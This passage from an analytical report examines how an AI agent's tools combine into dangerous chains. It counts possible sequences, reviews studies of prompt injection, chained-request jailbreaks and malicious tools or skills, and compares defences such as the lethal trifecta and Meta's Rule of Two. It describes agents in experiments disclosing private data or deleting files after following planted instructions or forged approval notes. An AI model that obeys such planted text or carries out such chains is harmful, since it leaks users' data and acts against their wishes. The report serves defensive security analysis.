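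Users also approve nearly everything. Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts at 93% in that article and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, although someone may reject a plan simply because they want a different design. A plan shows several steps together, but if the agent writes the plan before reading a planted email, the plan cannot show what the email will lead the agent to do.

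To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Outside the study, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

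These are a vendor's own figures, published to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscription plans on 14 August 2026. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the commands were obviously dangerous. Each call in a disclosure chain can look routine, so a user has even less to notice, but the study did not test chains.

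The automated check, a classifier built on a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it can evaluate a call together with earlier ones. Anthropic withholds the tools' results from it so that text planted in an email or web page cannot affect its decision. The classifier therefore often can't determine where an argument came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query result or made it up. To show a user or a classifier that a recipient's address came from a stranger's email, the software around the agent would have to record the origin of each piece of text and keep that record as the model copies text from one call to the next.

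## How the number of possible chains grows

If the office decides to review combinations as well as single tools, it has to estimate the work. The eight-tool agent could have 56 combinations, 512, or more than a billion, depending on what the reviewers count.

### Four counts for four questions

To check whether one tool's result can do harm through another tool, reviewers need to count ordered pairs. Any of the *n* tools can come first and any of the remaining *n* − 1 can come second, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, or 56 for eight tools. Order matters because an agent can disclose correspondence in an email only if it has read the inbox first.

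An agent can also call the same tool twice. With only `fetch_page` and `read_files`, it could download a page containing planted instructions, read a confidential file, and then download a second page whose address contains the file's text. An outsider could not achieve this if the agent called each tool only once. Reviewers therefore have to allow repetition when they count the possible sequences of exactly *k* calls. Each call can use any of the *n* tools, so there are *n*ᵏ sequences, or 512 for eight tools and three calls.

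An agent can make varying numbers of calls, so reviewers may want to count every sequence up to some length *L*. For *n* tools, where *n* is at least two, the total is *n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᴸ, which equals *n*(*n*ᴸ − 1)/(*n* − 1). Ten is a reasonable value for *L*. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners, which found, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), that 68% of production agents run at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. At one call per step, the office agent has about 1.2 billion possible sequences of up to ten calls.

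Before running an agent, the office may only want to know which tools it can safely install together. Order and repetition do not matter here, because each tool is either in the toolset or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Leaving out the empty set and the *n* sets with a single tool gives 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations, or 247 for eight tools.

| What the reviewers count | Formula | 8 tools | 15 tools | 30 tools | 100 tools |
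|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs of different tools | *n*(*n* − 1) | 56 | 210 | 870 | 9,900 |
| Sequences of three calls | *n*³ | 512 | 3,375 | 27,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sequences of one to ten calls | *n*(*n*¹⁰ − 1)/(*n* − 1) | 1.2 billion | 618 billion | 611 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁰ |
| Toolsets of two or more | 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 | 247 | 32,752 | 1.07 billion | 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

The number of two-call chains grows quadratically with the number of tools, and the number of longer chains grows faster. Doubling the tools from 15 to 30 multiplies the pairs by about four, the three-call sequences by eight, the ten-call sequences by about a thousand and the toolsets by almost 33,000. The tianpan.co blog post *Tool-Composition Privilege Escalation* describes an agent's permissions as the set of paths through its tools and claims that this set "grows quadratically", which is true only of two-step paths.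 Its example of roughly 200 two-step combinations for 15 tools is correct. Another post on the same site, *Tool Composition Sandbox Escape*, considers longer sequences and puts the possibilities for ten tools and five calls "in the hundreds of thousands", which is a little high, as the exact number is 100,000.

Reviewers can't keep the count down by checking only pairs, because three tools can be unsafe together even when every pair of them is safe. For example, an outsider can run code through an agent that has `fetch_page`, `write_file` and `run_tests`, but not through one that has only two of them. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with network zones. One tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no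 zone allows all three, so the paper's system checks the whole set together.

### The reviewers' time

Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each verdict. Reviewing 15 tools one at a time takes 3.75 hours. Reviewing every ordered pair of different tools takes 52.5 hours, and reviewing every three-call sequence, including those that repeat a tool, takes about 844 hours, or 21 working weeks.

A sixteenth tool adds only 15 minutes to the tool-by-tool review. But it can come before or after each of the other 15, so it adds 30 ordered pairs, which take 7.5 hours to review. It also adds 721 three-call sequences, which would take another 180 hours.

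Connecting an MCP server usually adds several tools at once. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 195 working servers from a random sample of 400 offered 2,766 tools, or about 14 each. A server of that size would take the office agent from 8 tools to 22, and from 56 ordered pairs to 462. Of the new pairs, 224 would combine one of the agent's existing tools with one of the server's, and no earlier review would have covered them.

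Reviewers can save time by ignoring order and repetition. Fifteen tools form 455 sets of three, which would take about 114 hours to review. Schneider and colleagues counted this way for a catalogue of 32 tools and got 4,960 sets of three, compared with 32,768 possible three-call sequences. The shortcut suits their rules, which give the same result whatever the order of the calls. It would not work for the deleted patent application, where the order of the calls determined whether a copy survived.

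Once somebody has written the rules, a computer can produce thousands of such verdicts quickly. Schneider and colleagues' program evaluated all 4,960 sets. The estimates in hours are for reviews where a person has to think about each combination.

### How many tools agents have

The numbers in the growth table are realistic for agents in 2026. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming. The table below shows the number of built-in tools in six of them, along with the combinations these would allow:

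| Agent | Built-in tools | Ordered pairs | Three-call sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pi | 7 | 42 | 343 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 272 | 4,913 |
| Claude Code | 43 | 1,806 | 79,507 |
| Hermes | 69 | 4,692 | 328,509 |
| OpenClaw | at least 109 | at least 11,772 | at least 1,295,029 |

The figure for Claude Code comes from its March 2026 source code, and the others come from versions current in July 2026. Users can also add tools from MCP servers, and Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public ones. Office agents can have similar numbers of tools. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes a 21-tool agent for Microsoft's Dynamics 365 business software, which allows 420 ordered pairs and 9,261 three-call sequences.

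Models choose tools less reliably when they have many to choose from. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, published in 2025, reports that OpenAI limited developers to 128 tools and suggested using fewer than 20 at a time. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Prime Video's engineering teams had this problem after loading hundreds of tools into one context.

Developers get around this limit by loading some tools only when the model needs them, which makes the toolset look smaller than it is. Claude Code starts with only some of its 43 tools and lets the model search for the others. Barbaste and colleagues found similar search functions in Hermes and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. For a security review, *n* has to include every tool the agent can find during a session, including those not loaded at the start.

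### Most short sequences match no attack

Only 20 of the office agent's 512 three-call sequences, or about 4%, follow the patterns from the earlier attacks. The agent has two tools that bring in outsiders' text, three that read private data and three outlets, so 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 sequences match U-P-S. Another 2 match U-W-X, because the agent has two tools for the first call and one for each of the others.

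This count requires each call to supply one label in a fixed order, which is too strict for disclosure. Earlier results stay in the context, so the agent may read the private data before it reads the planted text. `read_inbox` also supplies both at once. If the reviewers count every sequence in which an outlet follows both U and P, they get 72:

- In 57 sequences, the first two calls supply U and P between them and the last call is an outlet.
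- In another 15, the agent calls `read_inbox`, then an outlet, and then a tool that is not an outlet.

With the two U-W-X sequences, the total is 74, or about 14%.

A matching chain can be harmless. When the agent reads a customer's email, looks up the customer's record and sends a reply, it follows U-P-S while doing what the office wants.

Counting only chains in which one tool can supply another's input also reduces the number sharply. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 open-source agent applications with about 50 tools each. It started with tools whose inputs could reach a dangerous function, such as one that executes commands, and worked backwards to tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a stored file or database record. A language model then discarded chains that made no sense as part of a task. This left about 119 candidate chains per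 application, compared with the 125,000 three-call sequences that 50 tools allow.

The researchers checked 200 of the candidates by hand, and every link was correct in 183 of them. The method therefore rarely produces false connections, but the check did not measure how many risky chains it misses. Its list of dangerous functions has no email-sending functions, so the candidates would not include an ordinary disclosure through `send_email`.

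### What the counts leave out

The share of sequences that match an attack rises quickly with length, because an agent can make any number of harmless calls between the important ones. Only 4% of the office agent's three-call sequences follow an attack pattern, but about 82% of its ten-call sequences contain an outlet call after both U and P. Similarly, 168 of the 247 toolsets that the office could assemble from its eight tools permit disclosure to an outsider or the running of an outsider's code. Reviewers who see only the three-call figure could easily underestimate the toolset's risk.

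The formulas also treat all calls to a tool as the same. If the agent can choose among 1,000 files and 200 recipients, the single pair `read_files` and `send_email` covers 200,000 different actions. The agent might send a price list to a customer who asked for it, or the payroll to a stranger.

Some tools can do almost anything. Mini-SWE-Agent has no pairs in the table above, but its one tool runs any command the agent writes. On a computer with private files and internet access, that tool could read the files and send them out. Splitting it into ten narrow tools would raise every count and could make the agent safer.

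A count for one session also misses chains that continue in another. For example, the morning session saves the stranger's instruction in its notes, but the damage happens only when the afternoon session follows it. Counting each agent separately likewise misses chains that run across several agents. Two agents with eight tools each, none in common, have 512 three-call sequences each, or 1,024 in total. If they can pass results to each other freely, they have 4,096, the same as one agent with 16 tools.

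### Counting labels instead of tools

Reviewers can avoid most of this work by judging labels instead of individual tools. Five labels form 5³ = 125 ordered triples, whether the agent has 8 tools or 100. A one-time review at 15 minutes per triple would take about 31 hours. The reviewers would mark U-P-S, P-U-S and U-W-X as dangerous for the attacks considered here. When the office later adds a tool, someone has to label it, but the verdicts on the triples stay the same. Reviewers would need more verdicts only if a tool had a new kind of capability. For example, a sixth label for deleting files would raise the number of triples from 125 to 216.

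The reduction is even greater for toolsets. With 100 tools, there are 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible toolsets, but if reviewers only check which of the five labels are present, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations to consider. Seven of these contain all of U, P and S or all of U, W and X.

Schneider and colleagues reduced their catalogue in a similar way. Their 32 tools share 16 security policies, so the number of unordered pairs falls from 496 to 120 and the number of sets of three from 4,960 to 560. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to a much larger collection of 651 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. These skills form 211,575 pairs. With eight capability labels and ten forbidden patterns, the paper's program can check a newly installed skill against the existing set in less than a millisecond.

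A wrong label on one tool affects the results for every combination that includes it. If the office's reviewers forgot that `fetch_page` is an outlet, they would find 12 U-P-S sequences instead of 18 and approve the unsafe toolset of `read_inbox` and `fetch_page`. Wang and colleagues assigned their labels automatically by searching each skill's text and code for certain patterns, and they warn that the labels are "not ground truth".

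## How common exploitable chains are and how often attacks succeed

Reviewers can use labels to tell whether a toolset permits a dangerous chain, but not whether a model would run that chain when a stranger's email asked for it. Researchers have counted the chains that exist and measured how often models run them in laboratory tests, where no one is harmed, but we can infer little from these results about how often real users lose data.

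### A census of MCP tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and an open-source list. The researchers looked for three capabilities, which match the labels U, P and S: fetching text that outsiders may have written, reading private data, and sending text to an outside address.

A language model first read the tools' names, descriptions and inputs, one server at a time, and assigned capabilities to the tools. Three people checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools. The researchers then called the flagged tools in Cursor to see what each one did, using invented secrets and marked text where they could. They confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%).

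| Label | Confirmed tools | Servers with such a tool | Type of server with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 487 | 128 | Social media, 28% |
| P | 406 | 155 | Development and testing, 29% |
| S | 190 | 96 | Communication and email, 37% |

Only two servers had all three capabilities, so the 27.2% does not mean that a quarter of the servers are dangerous by themselves. Nearly every disclosure chain in the census needs tools from several servers and exists only once a user has connected them. Five servers picked at random from the census would together supply U, P and S about 4% of the time, and ten would do so about 21% of the time. Real users don't pick at random. Someone who wants an office agent will connect email and files first, and applications such as Cursor already have file and web tools.

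The confirmed share is probably too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts or keys that were hard to get, others needed elaborate setup, and several did not run reliably. Some of the 4,604 tools that dropped out between the two stages may therefore have the capabilities their descriptions suggest. The census also left out servers that were not packaged to start with a single command.

The labels look fairly accurate. In the first stage, the model found 98.0% of the capabilities that the human reviewers accepted, and 85.5% of the labels it assigned were correct. But the reviewers saw the model's reasoning before they decided, so they may have accepted some plausible mistakes.

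### Labelling tools against reviewing combinations

The confirmed tools allow up to 487 × 406 × 190 = 37,567,180 combinations of one tool for each role. At 15 minutes per verdict, a person would need about 9.4 million hours to review them all, or roughly 4,700 working years.

Labelling every tool took Zhao and colleagues 255 hours of computer time and 214 hours of manual checking (71 on the descriptions and 143 on the test runs). If each of three reviewers spent 214 hours, the manual total is 642 hours. Either figure is far smaller than 9.4 million, because the work grew with the number of tools rather than the number of combinations.

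The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of labelling. A label doesn't settle whether a particular combination is acceptable, and the 37 million combinations include many that no user would install together.

### What happened when researchers ran the chains

Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools whose capabilities they had confirmed. For nine chains, they combined tools from different servers at random. The tenth used a single Microsoft 365 server, which could read and send email. The researchers planted instructions where the first tool would find them, then asked Cursor to do something routine, such as fetch a page. They had set Cursor to run tools without confirmation, and they repeated each test ten times.

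Nine of the ten chains disclosed private data at least once, but the attack succeeded in only 36 of the 100 trials. Counting a chain as exploitable after one success is generous, because a chain that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials.

The most successful chain fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, and it worked in 8 of 10 trials. The chain that never worked required the agent to send out work plans as the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models follow planted instructions more readily when the tools seem to belong together. That would apply to the office agent, whose tools are designed to belong together.

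The researchers then tried the fetch-read-email chain with different models in five applications. They used three wordings of the planted text and made five attempts with each. Added up across applications and wordings, the results were:

| Model | Successful disclosures | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 | 15 | 60% |
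| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 | 0% |

The same three tools led to disclosure in three trials out of four with one model and never with another. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the models and report that each model behaved similarly in every application. But GPT-4.1 disclosed data in 9 of 15 trials in Codex and in none of 30 across Cline and the chat application Cherry Studio. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular model in a particular application, and an office that changes either one can't rely on the old figure.

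The two zeros are encouraging but don't prove the chain is safe with those models. If the trials were independent, zero successes in 75 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The researchers also used only three wordings, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting the text until something works. Even if each planted email had only a 1% chance of success, a stranger who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

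### When the user is the attacker

Attacks succeed much more often in experiments where the attacker instructs the agent directly. STAC, the study by Li and colleagues that includes the example of the deleted patent application, tested 483 chains of this kind.

GPT-4.1 planned each chain as two to six tool calls, all of which had to look harmless except the last. It then ran the calls in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office, and repaired any that failed. Another model wrote innocent-sounding requests to go with the earlier calls. The researchers gave the agent under test a ready-made conversation in which it seemed to have already carried out these requests, instead of sending them one by one. GPT-4.1 then had up to three turns to persuade the agent to make the final call.

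Averaged over eight models, the agents made the harmful final call in 91.2% of cases. Seven of the models had rates between 91% and 95%. The eighth, Magistral Small, had a rate of 77.8%, partly because it sometimes lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted.

Much of this success did not depend on the chain. In a comparison on 390 cases, a single request for the final action succeeded 72.8% of the time, and the full attack, which included the earlier steps, succeeded 95.1% of the time.

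The attacker also knew a lot about the environment, including what data it contained. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on live MCP servers for files and web browsing, where the attacker could see only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. The attack success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5%, and it fell to 12.5% when the attacker had to improvise without a prepared chain.

The researchers tried to protect GPT-4.1 by adding various instructions to its system prompt. The table gives the attacker's success rate after one turn and after three:

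| Added instruction | After one turn | After three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Use special characters to tell the user's text from the system's | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Avoid a list of common failures | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do so far | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow guidelines drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

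Weighing harms and benefits helped most at first, but after two more turns the attacker's success rate was nearly back to its earlier level. The guidelines stayed effective longer, but they came from earlier attacks in the same environments, and an office that has never been attacked would have no such record.

Giving the attacking model the exact text of the defence lowered its success after three turns by 7 to 10 percentage points. The model tried to argue its way around the defence instead of using its best tactic, which was to let the conversation lead naturally to the last step. This is weak evidence that the defences would withstand a knowledgeable attacker, because a person who had read them could keep using the better tactic.

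STAC's 91.2% success rate covers only chains that the researchers had already made to work, so it doesn't estimate what share of possible chains are exploitable. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to plan the attacks, carry them out and judge the results, and they ran each condition only once. The rates are for an older generation of models, from mid-2025 or earlier.

In *AgentLAB* (February 2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to newer models. Their attacker had up to 20 turns and reworded its requests whenever the agent resisted. They also tested attacks by outsiders, who planted text in several of the results the agent read during an ordinary task.

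| Model | User chains harmless-looking calls | Outsider plants instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 0.0% |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models became far better at ignoring instructions from outsiders but no better at refusing a user who spreads a harmful task over several steps. A model can learn to ignore instructions in an email, but to refuse its own user it has to recognise the harm from the sequence of steps.

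Two defences reduced tool chaining without stopping it. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 73.3% to 57.9%, and a classifier that screened the user's messages lowered it to 46.7%. For GPT-5.1 the corresponding figures were 75.7% and 48.6%.

The user-driven results matter most to the office if employees share an agent that has more access than they do.

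### Malicious tools and skills

The tools in all of these experiments worked as described. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied a different threat, in which the attacker has written one of the installed tools.

The malicious tool offers a useful service that complements a popular tool, such as checking that an address has the right format. Because the service sounds necessary, the agent calls the malicious tool just before or after the popular one. The malicious tool can then take extra private data as an input and send it to its author. It can also return false results. In one of the researchers' examples, it raised the share prices it returned by 10%.

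Li, Cui and colleagues collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, and could configure and run 66. For each of these, a program generated malicious companion tools and tested them with GPT-4o, five times before the target tool and five times after it. For 50 of the 66 tools, the agent called the companion as intended. The companion collected data in 48 cases and falsified data in 45.

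One success in five rounds was enough to count, so a companion that worked only 20% of the time would have had a 67% chance of passing in either position. But among the tools that the companions hijacked, the median success rate was 100% when the companion came first.

This threat differs from a chain of individually safe tools because one tool is malicious. A reviewer who reads that tool's code may notice that it requests data it doesn't need, and removing the tool ends the attack. By contrast, neither tool is malicious when a stranger's email leads an agent to disclose a document using `read_files` and `send_email`. A malicious tool may still pass a single inspection, because it can load a new description from its author's server after approval.

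Capability labels also help here. A tool that exchanges text with its author's server gets both the U and S labels, whatever its stated purpose. If the office installed an address checker that did this alongside `read_files`, the two tools would together complete the U-P-S chain.

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes a case that is harder to review. The attacker makes a small change to each of several skills, and each change is harmless unless the other altered skills run alongside it. A reviewer who inspects a single skill therefore won't see the harm or find an obvious culprit.

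In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (October 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues wrote malicious skills that work in sequence and tested them on some of the newest models in this research. One skill has the agent keep a progress note that truthfully records finished work but falsely claims that the user has approved a further step. A later skill tells the agent to act on the note. An agent asked to summarise a file and keep the original might therefore write the summary and then delete the file.

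The agents carried out the attacker's chosen action in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2%. The rate was 59% for Grok 4.5, 72% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 84% for GPT-5.4. An attempt counted as a success only if the action really took place.

In this experiment, the attack succeeded much more often when it was split across several skills. GPT-5.4 carried out the action in 84.3% of attempts with the full chain, 17.4% when the researchers merged the steps into one skill, and 3.5% when they planted the instruction directly. The attackers had advantages many real ones would lack. They knew the user's task in advance, improved their skills through trial runs, and started with the skills already available to the agent.

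Dong and colleagues also explain why reading the note carefully can't solve the problem. If the note looks exactly the same whether or not the user gave permission, an agent that decides from the note alone will have a rate of wrongly allowed actions and a rate of wrongly refused ones that add up to 100%. The total is the same whether the agent refuses everything, allows everything or guesses, and it can only do better by going back to the user's request. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to do that, the attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 59.1%, but the share of checks it passed on harmless tasks also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%.

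### What counts as a success

Results differ between studies partly because researchers counted different things. *CompoSkill* (2026) reports separately how often an agent assembled a risky chain and how often it produced the harmful effect. In one agent framework, DeepSeek-V4 assembled the chain in 64.1% of runs and produced the effect in 45.6%.

Attack success rates can vary widely depending on what a study counts as success. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of tools that turn malicious after an update, Claude Code modified the attacker's target file in all 100 runs of one test, but only 23 runs produced the content the attacker wanted. Both figures matter because the file's owner may have lost the original content even in the other 77 runs.

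Newer models have also improved against some attacks but not others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on eight malicious-tool attacks. The average attack success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower for the newer models on four of the attacks, 6 points lower on another, and unchanged on the remaining three.

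### Harm outside the laboratory

These percentages are rates per attempt, measured after somebody has already planted the text, installed the malicious tool or begun the conversation. They don't estimate how often agents harm real users. For that, researchers would also need to know how many agents have tools the attack can exploit, how often attackers try, and how often a person or another safeguard stops the chain.

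Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let the agent run every call without approval. The researchers' decision to switch off confirmation was realistic for those users. Other users have a safeguard that the laboratory success rates for attacks leave out, although tired users often approve dangerous calls anyway.

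None of the incidents described earlier is a proven case of an outsider harming real users through an agent's tools. The evidence is firmer for attackers who give the agent its instructions themselves. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on a real espionage campaign whose operators broke their work into small, innocent-looking tasks for the model.

A lack of reported cases is also weak evidence of safety, because a successful chain can be hard to notice. If the office agent sent a confidential file to a stranger, the logs would show an account reading a document it was allowed to read and then sending an email. An investigator would have to connect the two entries and know that the worker had never asked for the email.

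## Rules that forbid combinations of capabilities

In the simplest combination review, reviewers label each tool, list the label sets that no session may contain, and reject any toolset whose combined labels include a forbidden set. For example, if the office forbids {U, P, S}, it can't install `read_inbox` and `send_email` together.

Let L(T) be the set of all labels on the tools in toolset T. The reviewers reject T if F ⊆ L(T) for some forbidden set F. Adding a tool can add labels but never remove them, so a rejected toolset stays unacceptable when the office adds more tools, and an approved toolset needs a new check each time.

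### The lethal trifecta

The best-known forbidden set comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). It combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. These correspond to P, U and S. Willison interprets the last capability broadly, so it includes tools that load an image or show a link for the user to click.

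Willison wrote the rule for people who assemble their own toolsets. Vendors had fixed almost all the data-theft flaws he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but no vendor can do this for a combination that a user creates. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

Later evidence supports him on this point. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that Willison (2025) discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the originally reported success rates were mostly near zero. A rule about toolsets doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker.

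The office agent's full toolset fails the trifecta test. The office could instead exclude the tools with one of the labels from each session. Excluding U leaves six tools, and excluding either P or S leaves five. This is more flexible than refusing a label altogether, because every tool remains available in some session. The trifecta test rules out 160 of the 247 toolsets with at least two tools.

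The rule against the trifecta allows eight toolsets that let an outsider run code. The two smallest combine `write_file` and `run_tests` with either `fetch_page` or `read_inbox`. The set with `fetch_page` has no access to private data, and the set with `read_inbox` cannot send data out, but in both a stranger's text can end up in a file that the agent runs. Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways for an injection to do real harm: it can move private data to an unauthorised destination, or it can let untrusted content trigger a capability the agent was not supposed to have. The trifecta does not address the second.

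The office could also forbid {U, W, X}. Together, the two rules reject exactly the 168 toolsets that permit either attack, but reviewers would have to add a rule for each further kind of harm they thought of.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm with a single rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

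- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh session should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation".

Meta illustrates the options with an email assistant. It can have B and C if it reads only messages from trustworthy senders, or A and C if it has no sensitive data, for example in a test environment. It can also have A and B if it sends messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The last option is the most practical for the office agent, because it has to read strangers' mail and look up customers. The office would therefore make the worker approve each outgoing message.

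Some of Meta's other controls limit what a tool can do without removing it. The travel assistant in Meta's example can request only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself. If the office restricted `fetch_page` in the same way, an agent could no longer put private text in an address, and the tool would lose its S label.

In the eight-tool example, A corresponds to U, and C covers S and W. C also covers X, since running code can change files. It is less clear what B covers. It certainly includes P, but the software project that `write_file` and `run_tests` work on may also count as a sensitive system, in which case both tools have property B. The choice affects the results:

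| Rule | Toolsets rejected, out of 247 | Accepted toolsets that let an outsider run code |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | 160 | 8 |
| Rule of Two, B means private data only | 172 | 4 |
| Rule of Two, B includes the software project | 184 | 0 |

All three versions forbid every toolset that permits disclosure. The Rule of Two also forbids combining `read_inbox` with `write_file`, the pair the agent used in the morning session to save a stranger's instruction among the company's documents. The trifecta allows that pair because neither tool can send data out.

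The broadest version rejects 16 toolsets that permit neither of the two attacks. Some of these are still risky, since an outsider could use `read_inbox` and `write_file` to overwrite a contract. Others seem harmless, such as `fetch_page` with `run_tests`, because the agent cannot save the outsider's code.

### Are two properties safe?

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison welcomed the rule but objected to this label for A and C, because untrusted input can cause harmful changes even if the agent cannot access private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

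Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. To decide whether an agent has B, reviewers must check what it can read and also judge which systems would matter if a stranger could change them. In the office, `fetch_page`, `write_file` and `run_tests` are acceptable if the tests run on a disposable copy of the project, but not if customers will receive the resulting software.

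The pair B and C has a different weakness. A user's own requests are not untrustworthy inputs, so the rule does not stop a user from having an agent delete the last copy of a patent application. It also does not stop an agent from accidentally including internal prices in an email to a supplier. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve, and recommends using it alongside least privilege.

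### Kirin and Android permissions

Security researchers tried rules that forbid combinations of permissions on phones long before language models used tools. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel, 2009) describes a system called Kirin for Android, where each app came with a list of the permissions it requested. When a user installed an app, Kirin compared this list with a set of rules and could reject the app without examining its code.

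One rule rejected any app that could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because it could eavesdrop on conversations. Another covered apps that could read the phone's precise location, use the internet and start when the phone was switched on, because they could track its owner. Many legitimate apps needed one or two of these permissions.

The researchers tested Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android store. They found five with dangerous functionality, and another five that asked for dangerous rights but, judging by their descriptions, reasonably needed them. The rules therefore interrupted few installations, but about half of the apps they flagged had a legitimate reason for the combination.

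Checking combinations at installation takes just as little work for agents, but the results are harder to carry over for two reasons. Android defined the permissions and enforced them, so an app without internet permission could not simply open a connection. The labels on an agent's tools are descriptions somebody wrote, and nothing prevents a tool from doing more than its labels indicate.

A legitimate purpose is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a phone app. The developer's code determined what a phone app did with its permissions, so users could reasonably accept a risky combination from a developer they trusted. The office agent has a good reason to read mail, look up customers and send replies, but a stranger's email can redirect it to another purpose after installation.

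### Separation of duty

Businesses have an even older rule against dangerous combinations, called separation of duty. In a purchasing department, for example, the person who orders goods should not also authorise payment, because they could then pay for an order that never existed. More generally, a company may require at least *k* people to complete a sensitive task.

Many computer systems give people permissions through roles, such as "warehouse" or "finance", and can enforce separation of duty by making some roles mutually exclusive. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, warn against confusing such a rule with its purpose. If one role has every permission needed for a sensitive task, a person with that role can complete the task alone, even if they can hold no other role. The same problem arises with an agent whose only tool runs any command,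 because reviewers can accept or reject the tool but have no combination to forbid.

Their mathematical results show that a computer can quickly check whether people's roles obey the exclusion rules, but that checking whether the rules guarantee separation of duty is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is true even when each rule excludes only a pair of roles and the goal is only to stop one person from having all the permissions. Programs can still solve many such problems in practice, and five capability labels have only 32 combinations, so computing time is not an obstacle for the office. Its reviewers still need to check that the sets they forbid prevent the harm they have in mind.

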